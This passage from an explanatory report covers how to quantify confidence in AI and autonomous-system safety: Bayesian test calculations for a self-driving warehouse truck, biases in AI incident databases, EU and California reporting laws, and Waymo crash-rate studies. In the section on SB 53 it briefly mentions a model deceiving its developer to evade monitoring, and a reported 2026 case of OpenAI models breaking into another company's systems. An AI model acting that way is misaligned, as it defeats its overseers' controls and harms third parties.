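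For the truck, let $q$ be the assessor's starting belief that the miss rate is at most $e$, here 1 in a million. Let $r$ be the rate the operator wants to claim, 1 in 100,000. After $n$ encounters without a miss, the calculation has three steps:

1. The assessor believes with probability $q$ that the miss rate is at most $e$, but can't say where in that range it lies. The worst case is that it is exactly $e$, because a truck at that rate is the good truck least likely to have a clean record. Its chance of one is $(1-e)^n$.
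2. The remaining probability, $1-q$, could belong to any rate above $e$. The worst case is a rate just above $r$. A truck at that rate narrowly breaks the claim, so it is the bad truck most likely to have a clean record. Its chance of one is $(1-r)^n$.
3. The confidence is the share of clean records that come from good trucks:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{q(1-e)^n}{q(1-e)^n + (1-q)(1-r)^n}$$

Imagine 1,000 trucks, of which 800 are good and 200 are bad. After 100,000 encounters each, about 724 of the good trucks and 74 of the bad ones would still have a clean record, so the confidence is 724/798, or 91%. After 300,000 encounters the numbers would be 593 and 10, and the confidence 98%. It depends heavily on the starting belief:

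| Encounters without a miss | $q$ = 80% | $q$ = 50% | $q$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 71% | 21% |
| 300,000 | 98% | 94% | 62% |
| 500,000 | 99.7% | 99% | 91% |

With $q$ at 80%, the operator reaches 95% confidence after about 173,000 encounters, or 173 days instead of 300. With $q$ at 50%, it needs about 327,000 encounters, more than the $3/p$ rule requires. Strigini reports the same pattern for fatal accidents with self-driving cars. A starting belief of 90% cut the required miles to a quarter of the number needed with testing alone, while a starting belief of 10% increased them.

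Adding engineering evidence can lengthen the test because the two 95% figures mean different things. Under the $3/p$ rule, a truck exactly at the bound would fail the test 95% of the time. Here, 95% is the probability that this particular truck meets its claim, which depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

If $q$ is zero, the confidence is zero however long the test lasts. It is also zero if an assessor declines to give a value for $q$, because $q$ could then be zero. The worst case is a truck that misses, say, 1.0001 people in 100,000, which no realistic test could distinguish from a truck that just meets the claim.

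The assessor must also start with some confidence in a better rate than the one the operator wants to claim. If the assessor is 80% confident only that the truck meets its claim, then $e$ equals $r$, the powers in the formula cancel, and the confidence stays at 80% however long testing continues. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than $e$. Bishop and colleagues show that experts can avoid this limit if they give some probability to the system having no faults, the possible perfection that Littlewood and Rushby considered for monitors.

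The operator therefore needs reasons to believe that the truck is ten times better than claimed. These might include a proof of the scanner's software, a brake analysis and an earlier trial that looked for joint failures. They can't include the 300,000 encounters, because the assessor would then count the same evidence twice.

Such grounds are scarcer for the detector, which makes evidence from operation even more important, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to supply them by combining tests of a classifier's robustness with data on how often it receives each kind of input. This gives an estimate of the probability that the classifier gets a random input wrong, which an assessor could use as a starting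 belief.

### After a failure

A single missed stop can permanently reduce to zero the assessor's confidence that the truck misses at most 1 person in a million. A truck that never misses anyone meets this limit. In the worst case, all the trucks that meet it are of this kind, so one miss rules them all out.

To avoid this, the assessor also has to defend a lower limit, such as that no truck of this type misses fewer than 1 person in 10 million. With that limit and $q$ at 80%, one miss in 300,000 encounters reduces the confidence from 98% to 44%. The truck would need about 620,000 encounters in total, with no second miss, to reach 95% confidence.

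The records also have to show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's planned move, and can err by blocking a safe move or allowing a dangerous one. The assessor wants to bound the two kinds of error together and has set a lower limit on their total.

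If the log records only that the monitor failed once, enough further successes will restore the assessor's confidence. But if it also records which kind of error occurred, no number of successes will be enough, because in the worst case a good monitor makes only the other kind of error, and the failure then proves that this monitor isn't a good one. An assessor who can defend a separate lower limit for each kind of error can regain confidence, but in one of the paper's examples this took about a thousand times as much failure-free operation as with the less detailed log.

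The vaguer log therefore made the assessor overconfident, even with worst-case assumptions at every step. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every combination of errors consistent with the log and use the lowest.

They also consider an assessor who doubts that the outcomes are independent. As the run without failures gets longer, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run could also mean that conditions have stayed unusually easy.

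### Evidence from before a change

When the truck or the warehouse changes, it is hard to say how much the old safety record still proves. Restarting the record from zero is cautious, but Strigini finds it absurd that a long safe record should prove nothing after an upgrade meant to make a vehicle safer.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a worst-case answer for when operating conditions change. In its example, a self-driving car has driven through a city's autumn and winter and is about to drive through spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each period, and wants to claim at most 1 in 1,000 for the summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is also 90% confident that the car does no worse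 in summer than in winter.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the worst-case confidence in the claim is 84% if the assessor ignores the winter record. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 90%. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add little, because the assessor's beliefs about the two seasons limit how much the winter record can raise confidence.

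The weather statistics alone don't justify the 90% belief. Fewer adverse scenarios make failures rarer only if the failures occur in the scenarios the assessor classed as adverse. A car that copes well with rain but misses cyclists in low evening sun might do worse in summer. The truck's operator would have a stronger case after installing barriers at the rack ends, because it knows people stepping out from behind racks caused most of the joint misses. It couldn't use this calculation after retraining the detector, because the method assumes the system itself stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

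### Several strands of evidence

Many safety cases use engineering arguments and measured rates as separate strands supporting the same conclusion. Kläs and colleagues, for example, use one strand to argue that the developers reduced risk as far as was reasonably practicable, and another to show that the failure rate meets a target. Good design helps the system meet the target, but only evidence from testing and operation counts towards showing that it does.

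Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, calculate how much confidence a second strand of evidence adds. Their example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing makes the assessor 95% confident of this, and automated code analysis alone would make the assessor 90% confident. If the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% are independent, they multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

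This result assumes that the strands are independent. If the assessor is only 90% sure that they are, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined confidence by 90% and get 89.5%. This looks too low, since testing alone gave 95% and a second strand shouldn't reduce it. Their own lower limit, for strands that overlap completely, is the confidence of the better strand.

A shared assumption limits how much extra strands of evidence can help. Suppose the truck's operator has a test result that gives 95% confidence and an engineering argument that gives 90%. Both rely on the same survey of how people move around the warehouse, which the testers used to choose which encounters to test and the engineers used to set the height of the scanner's beam. Suppose also that there is a 4% chance that the survey is badly wrong, in which case neither strand supports the claim.

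That 4% is already part of the doubt about each strand. The rest of the doubt, about 1% for the test and 6% for the argument, multiplies to less than 0.1%, but the shared 4% is not reduced. The combined confidence is therefore about 96%, which leaves eight times as much doubt as the independent calculation gives. A second survey might raise this confidence, but a third strand based on the same survey would barely change it. The Bayesian calculation has the same problem if one mistake affects both $q$ and the choice of test encounters.

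### Judgement presented as a number

The main objection to these methods is that assessors choose the value of $q$ by judgement. Two competent assessors could read the same design documents and choose 50% and 90%. After 100,000 encounters without a miss, the first would have 71% confidence in the truck and the second 96%. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) raises the same problem with methods that score whole safety arguments. Those methods need a reliable confidence value for each part of the argument, but the values are uncertain and subjective.

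Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tested twelve such methods for NASA. They looked for cases where each method gave an implausible answer, altering its inventors' own example where possible. They found such cases for nine methods. Two of the other three had no worked example to alter, and the third had an unsuitable one.

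Some of the methods could hide missing evidence, or evidence against the claim. For example, if an assessor is certain that one of the truck's 21 hazards is not under control but 99% confident that each of the other 20 is, a simple average still gives 94%. In other cases, the result changed with the arbitrary scope analysts had given each hazard.

Graydon and Holloway found attempts at empirical support for only two methods. For one, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. Their ratings differed from the method's by roughly one point, about as much as they differed from the students' own earlier ratings. For the other, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that the method would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Neither study shows that the scores can be used to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed more validation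 before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

Conservative Bayesian inference was not among the twelve methods that Graydon and Holloway examined. Its formula is a theorem, so the result follows from the assumptions, but that result is only as good as $q$. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their method withstands Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. Their method checks that every step of an argument is logically sound before calculating a score, so it rejects any argument that leaves a hazard uncontrolled.

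The choice of formula can still change the result greatly. In one of their examples, an assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident about three groups of hazards, which account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk. Their new method averages the three confidence figures, weighted by share of risk, and gives 90.5%. Their previous method multiplied the three figures, which would give 68%.

Defenders of the numbers reply that assessors have to judge how strong the evidence is even if they don't put a number on it. Bishop and colleagues give the example of Sizewell B's primary protection system, which had an original target of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this, so after a review of the whole plant they settled for 1 in 1,000. The regulators accepted that figure before the statistical tests, based on the development process and analysis of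 the code. The assessors had judged the evidence good enough, but it was never clear how confident they were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be.

Words can hide disagreement too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, people understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. As an example of misleading numbers, they cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had serious concerns about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

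The reply is right that every decision to use a system implies some value of $q$, but that doesn't make 80% the correct one. Assessors can use the formula without settling on a value by calculating how strong the starting belief $q$ would have to be to reach a given level of confidence. For 95% confidence in the truck, $q$ has to be at least 89% after 100,000 encounters without a miss, 56% after 300,000 and 17% after 500,000. Assessors who can't agree on a value for $q$ might all agree that it is above 17%.

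### Starting small

An operator that can't yet justify wide use of a system may be able to justify limited use, and can then collect evidence for the next step. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests understanding aircraft certification this way. Flight tests are far too short to support a prediction that an aircraft type will complete its whole service life without failure. Together with engineering evidence, they may be enough to support that prediction for the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If those fly safely, their record helps to justify a larger fleet for the next six months.

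In Strigini's numerical example of this process, an assessor is initially 90% confident that a vehicle's design makes accidents extremely rare, and one vehicle then runs for a year without an accident. Even in the worst case, the chance of no accident in the next five vehicle-years is about 94%, so the operator can run five vehicles for a year. If they have no accidents either, the record is six vehicle-years long and justifies another thirty vehicle-years at the same confidence. The fleet can keep growing in this way, although there is never strong evidence that it will be safe for its whole lifetime.

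For the truck's first days at work, the useful figure is the chance that it misses the next person it meets. This question has a different worst case from the one about the claimed bound, and Bishop and colleagues show how to calculate it. With $q$ at 80%, the results are:

| Encounters without a miss | Highest chance of missing the next person |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5 |
| 1,000 (one day) | 1 in 12,000 |
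| 10,000 (ten days) | just under 1 in 100,000 |
| 300,000 (300 days) | 1.3 in a million |

Before the first encounter, the assessor's stated belief is compatible with a 20% chance that the truck misses everyone. A single day without a miss makes that possibility negligible. The people who meet the truck that day therefore face by far the greatest uncertainty, and the evidence from their encounters mostly protects those who come later. In a warehouse, the people who meet it first are likely to be employees who had little say in the matter.

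An operator testing a self-driving truck can protect people nearby by having someone follow it with a stop button, or by running it so slowly that a collision would do little harm. Both precautions make the evidence harder to interpret. If the follower presses the button, someone has to work out whether the truck would have stopped by itself. Salako and Muhammad note that working this out depends on a model and may not be conclusive. A slow truck also has more time to detect people, so its record is weaker evidence of how it will perform at full speed.

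Strigini says that staged deployment limits the risk to the public, while the manufacturer still risks being badly wrong and having to recall its vehicles. If the manufacturer is wrong, the first people exposed to the vehicles could also be hurt. They can use the calculation to estimate how large that risk might be, but whether it is acceptable depends on what they have been told, whether they can refuse, and who pays if they are hurt.

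## What incident records can show

Once the truck is in service, people can also learn about its safety from incident reports. A single incident shows that a failure can happen, and an investigation may show why. To work out how often it happens, you also need to know how much people used the system and what share of the incidents they reported.

### Learning from one incident

Suppose a ceiling camera films the truck passing a metre from a worker at full speed. The operator had claimed that the truck cannot exceed walking pace when anything is within three metres, provided that the scanner measures distance correctly and the brakes work. The film shows that either the claim or one of its assumptions is false, so the operator can no longer rely on the claim. A claim that the truck misses fewer than 1 in 100,000 stops could still be true, because it allows for an occasional miss.

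This reasoning works only if the incident happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. An entry there is a reason to investigate, but it may not prove that the incident happened.

Investigators need records from the time of an incident to establish its cause. If a truck's detector misses a worker and the truck has saved its camera images, engineers can run the same version of the detector on them to see whether it misses the worker again. Without such records they have to guess, as AECL did when it blamed a microswitch for the Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton. For AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system details and information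 about the tools as key evidence. Public databases contain none of this evidence, so outsiders can seldom establish a cause from these databases.

Knowing the cause of a failure can help an operator estimate how often it happens. If the detector always misses people who crouch behind half-empty pallets, the operator can work out the rate of these misses by counting how often staff crouch there, without waiting for more incidents. This rate doesn't include misses from causes nobody has found.

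### From reports to a rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = \text{uses} \times \text{incidents per use} \times \text{share of incidents reported}$$

Suppose a supplier has 20 trucks in warehouses like the operator's. In 100 days they have 2 million encounters with people, and customers report 12 missed stops. The supplier thinks customers report between 10% and 60% of missed stops. At 60%, 12 reports mean 20 missed stops, or 1 per 100,000 encounters. At 10%, they mean 120, or 6 per 100,000. The trucks' rate of missed stops is therefore between one and six times the claimed limit.

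Chance widens this range. A count of 12 is compatible with a long-run average from about 6 to 21, so the rate could be as low as 0.5 or as high as 10 per 100,000.

To estimate the share of incidents that customers report, the supplier could compare their reports with a second source. Suppose it reviews ceiling-camera footage from a few sites and finds 10 missed stops, 3 of which customers had reported. The best estimate is 30%, but with so few cases the share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The footage also has to be a fair sample. If both the cameras and the customers tend to miss incidents behind the racks, the supplier will overestimate the share reported and underestimate the incident rate.

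If the supplier doesn't know the number of encounters, it can't calculate a rate from the 12 reports. If 60% of missed stops are reported, 12 reports correspond to 20 missed stops. That would be 1 per 1,000 encounters if there were 20,000 encounters, or 1 per 100 million if there were 2 billion.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data collected for monitoring or legal compliance can be accurate and still not support comparisons between systems. Their main example is US crash reporting for automated vehicles, where a company that drives more miles has more chances to appear in the records. They also point out that the company running a system usually has the best data on its use, and may have an interest in the result.

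### When nobody has reported anything

A supplier with no reports may argue that its system is safe, because otherwise somebody would have reported an incident by now. This argument needs four things to be true:

- Someone notices the harm. A worker who walks away without seeing how close the truck came has nothing to report.
- They attribute it to the AI system. A rejected loan applicant may know only that the bank said no.
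- They report it, and the report reaches whoever is counting.
- People have used the system enough for failures to appear.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and an entry in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and count it as an incident. Because the losses multiply, only 12% of cases would reach the database if each filter let through 70%, and fewer than 2% would if each let through 50%.

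The value of a clean record depends on how surprising it would be if the system were unsafe. Suppose a system harms someone once in 100,000 uses. The chance that nobody has reported any harm is:

| Uses | 60% reported | 10% reported | 1% reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 89% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 200,000 | 30% | 82% | 98% |
| 2 million | under 0.001% | 14% | 82% |

A lack of reports after 2 million uses is strong evidence against this rate of harm if people report most incidents, but nearly worthless if they report only 1 in 100. Without a defensible minimum for the share of incidents reported, the lack of reports sets no upper limit on the rate.

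A clean incident record is most convincing for harms that nobody could overlook. If faulty software had destroyed an airliner, investigators would very probably have found out, so Daniels and Tudor's clean record for airliner software is real evidence. Such a record is much weaker evidence about slow or scattered harms. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

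### How the public databases gather cases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles they happen to read. Human editors sort these into incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated events. The engineers use "hazard" more narrowly. The monitor keeps between 10 and 30 events a day, as the OECD gives both figures.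 Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

The OECD's incident monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so it may count later coverage, such as news of a lawsuit filed a year after an injury, as a new incident. The OECD also changed how it classifies incidents in November 2024 and is still relabelling older cases, which makes comparisons across that date unreliable. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably covers only some incidents.

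Studies have found several kinds of bias in these collections. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) concludes that the AI Incident Database is not a representative sample. Journalists favour surprising or controversial cases, and only a very small fraction of the incidents they report reach the database. Almost all of those come from English-language media. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) adds that people who submit and review cases by hand classify them inconsistently.

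Companies that are large, or open about their failures, tend to look worse in incident records. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built from media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which draws its records from public disclosures, finds that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible, while people seldom report the safeguards that worked. It warns that its counts do not estimate how common incidents are or how risky a vendor is. A customer who chose the vendor with the fewest entries might well be choosing the one that discloses the least.

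Some harms hardly appear in incident records. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from three public collections. The cases were mostly acute or alarming events, because harms such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event that an adult would report. Every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, litigant or regulator, rather than a child.

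These collections are still useful for finding failures that a hazard analysis has missed. The truck's engineers could search them for accidents involving similar machines and check whether their own design prevents each accident, even a rare or unusual one.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

If use of a system doubles and press attention triples the share of incidents that people report, the number of reported incidents rises sixfold even though the system is as safe as before. The number can also rise while a system gets safer.

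Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these effects for chatbots and self-harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a US user who had sought support. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model's estimate of the number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that summarised large numbers of cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Matches in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 to 77, but removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

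They therefore estimated the totals from other sources:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which US users sought support about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded harmfully | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose by about 70%, while the rate per conversation fell by nearly half.

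This example shows why exposure matters, but the estimate is fragile. The fall in the rate comes from figures that OpenAI published about its own models, and Mengesha and colleagues applied those figures to every other chatbot. OpenAI measured responses in "challenging" conversations, so the rates in ordinary use may be lower in both years. Mengesha and colleagues also ran simulations that allowed for rough uncertainty in their estimates. Use rose while harm per conversation fell or stayed level in 59% of the simulations, harm per conversation rose in 10%, and the trends were too weak to classify in 32%.

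*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that use of AI in general is rising substantially faster than incidents involving it. This too is weak evidence that AI is becoming safer, because the paper has only three yearly data points and its index of incidents mixes near misses with actual harm.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a model to correct incident counts. The model divides the counts by a proxy for the amount of use, allows for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to adjust for public attention. Adjusting for attention could hide part of a real increase in harm if people are searching for a topic because more of them are being harmed.

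### Who has to report incidents

Mandatory reports could avoid some of the bias in news coverage. According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 only the EU, California and New York had laws specifically requiring reports of AI incidents, with New York's requirement starting in 2027. Other rules cover some products that contain AI, such as automated vehicles and medical devices.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, for example for hiring or credit scoring. They have to tell the national authorities about any serious incident, which means one that leads to:

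- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The AI Act usually gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The company must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. These rules appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

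In December 2026, this duty does not yet bind anyone in practice. An amending regulation, which the law firm Cobalt reports entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules on which Article 73 depends. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new starting dates for incident reporting as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The warehouse truck would probably remain exempt even then, because the amended Act excludes products covered by the EU's machinery regulation from Article 73.

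Since August 2025, the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have required providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes a draft of the accompanying code of practice, which also committed signatories to report the chain of events and a root-cause analysis.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models. They have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

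- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident it covers, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

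Neither Article 73 of the EU Act nor SB 53 requires a company to say in an incident report how much people used the system. Under the text of SB 53 reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Article 72 of the EU Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data throughout a system's life, so they may know how much it was used even though Article 73 doesn't require them to report it.

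Outsiders will also see little of what companies report. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state will produce an anonymised yearly summary. If a summary listed three incidents one year and six the next, nobody could tell from those numbers whether models had become more dangerous, more widely used or more closely watched.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't, such as a truck failing to stop for someone who jumps aside. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but no widely adopted system does so for AI. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. SB 53 includes one kind, since a model's deception can count as an incident before it has hurt anybody.

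Near misses are useful to investigate because they are more common than injuries and often have the same causes. Suppose the truck misses one stop every 100 days, and 1 missed stop in 50 injures someone. An operator that records only injuries would wait almost 14 years on average for the first one. If it recorded every missed stop, it would have something to investigate after about 100 days, and the person who jumped aside could describe what happened.

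Without records of near misses, a fault can go unnoticed until it harms someone. The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but its interlocks blocked the dangerous doses. Each blocked dose was a near miss, and an investigation might have exposed the error before Therac-25 patients died.

It is hard to estimate an injury rate from near misses, because the ratio of near misses to injuries depends on the cause. People may jump clear of a truck in an open aisle almost every time, but rarely when they are caught between it and a wall. An operator that concentrates on the most frequent kinds of near miss could therefore halve the total but prevent hardly any injuries.

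People also have less reason to report an event that hurt nobody, especially if they expect blame. Staff will probably report more events if the operator promises not to punish them for it. A manager whose bonus depends on a low number of reports would have a reason not to make that promise.

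## Crash rates of robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, and US law requires it to report their crashes. Anyone can therefore calculate how often the cars crash in ordinary use, which is rarely possible for an AI system. The estimate is much more precise for crashes that cause injuries than for fatal crashes, because fatal crashes are so rare.

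### How many miles without a death?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the $3/p$ rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles.

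Measuring the death rate takes far longer than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive until its crashes had caused about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving before selling them.

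In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of these cars, this would have been fairly strong evidence that their death rate was lower than that of human drivers, because a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5.2% chance of driving that far without a death.

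But at least two crashes in those miles were fatal. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that nobody was blaming the Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo in Tempe, near Phoenix. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) repeats Waymo's account that the car was yielding to a pedestrian, and that another vehicle hit the rider less than a second after the first collision and drove off.

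The 271 million miles cover neither the date nor the city of a third death. In August 2026, a vehicle in Dallas hit a pedestrian and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo, according to the police account in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a page on a law firm's site, lists the same three crashes and says the records don't establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

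With two deaths, a fleet would have to drive 578 million miles to pass the RAND test. A fleet as deadly as the average American driver would have a 43% chance of two or fewer deaths in 271 million miles, so this comparison provides very little evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers.

Both crashes belong in a comparison with human drivers, even though other people seem to have caused them, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was hit while waiting at a light. Excluding such crashes from Waymo's record would mean excluding them from the human one as well, and national death counts don't separate them.

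The RAND figure is also a poor match for Waymo's record because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. The RAND figure also covers freeways and country roads. A better benchmark comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by IIHS, the institute that ran the reflective-clothing tests. In and around four of Waymo's cities, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes rather than two.

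A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as those drivers would still have had two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. This suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes, but it falls just short of the usual standard of evidence. Waymo says much the same, and doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because its cars have driven too few miles.

### What companies have to report

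Injuries are common enough to measure, but robotaxi companies and human drivers report them under different rules. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. At first the rule covered any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold to roughly the level at which human drivers have to call the police. California has separately required companies testing self-driving cars to report any amount of damage since 2014.

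Human drivers in California and Texas have to report a crash if it injures someone or does more than $1,000 of damage. In Arizona the threshold is $300. Many drivers ignore these rules, and Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of injury crashes and over half of all crashes are never reported to police. Comparing the raw counts of robotaxi and human crashes would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

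No federal rule requires companies to report mileage.

### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues dealt with the difference in reporting by reading every report that companies had filed on Level 4 vehicles, which can drive without human supervision in certain conditions. They removed duplicates from the 1,692 reports for July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded about a quarter of these because they were not on a public road, were not crashes or happened while a person was driving. Excluding two more that had no usable description left 736.

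For each of the 736 incidents, the three authors asked whether "a reasonable person [would] have reported this incident to police" if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted any crash in which an airbag opened, but generally not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. If two authors agreed, their judgment stood, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged 80 crashes reportable and another 79 "maybe" reportable, and to be cautious they counted both groups, which together make up 22% of the total.

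Waymo's cars had 64 of the 159 crashes while driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a difference of 68%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75%. By city, the figures are:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
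|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is based on only two crashes, so it provides almost no evidence about whether robotaxis crash more or less often than human drivers. Two crashes are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

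The result depends on the authors' judgement about which incidents were reportable. They excluded 308 of the 372 driverless Waymo incidents. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. But only a large error would change the conclusion. For Waymo to do no better than human drivers, 203 incidents would have to be reportable, which would mean the authors had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308.

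They could partly check these judgments because some company reports mention police involvement. Reports mentioned the police for 68% of the crashes they judged reportable, 42% of those they were unsure about and 16% of those they dismissed. If 16% of the dismissed Waymo incidents should have been counted, Waymo's crash rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

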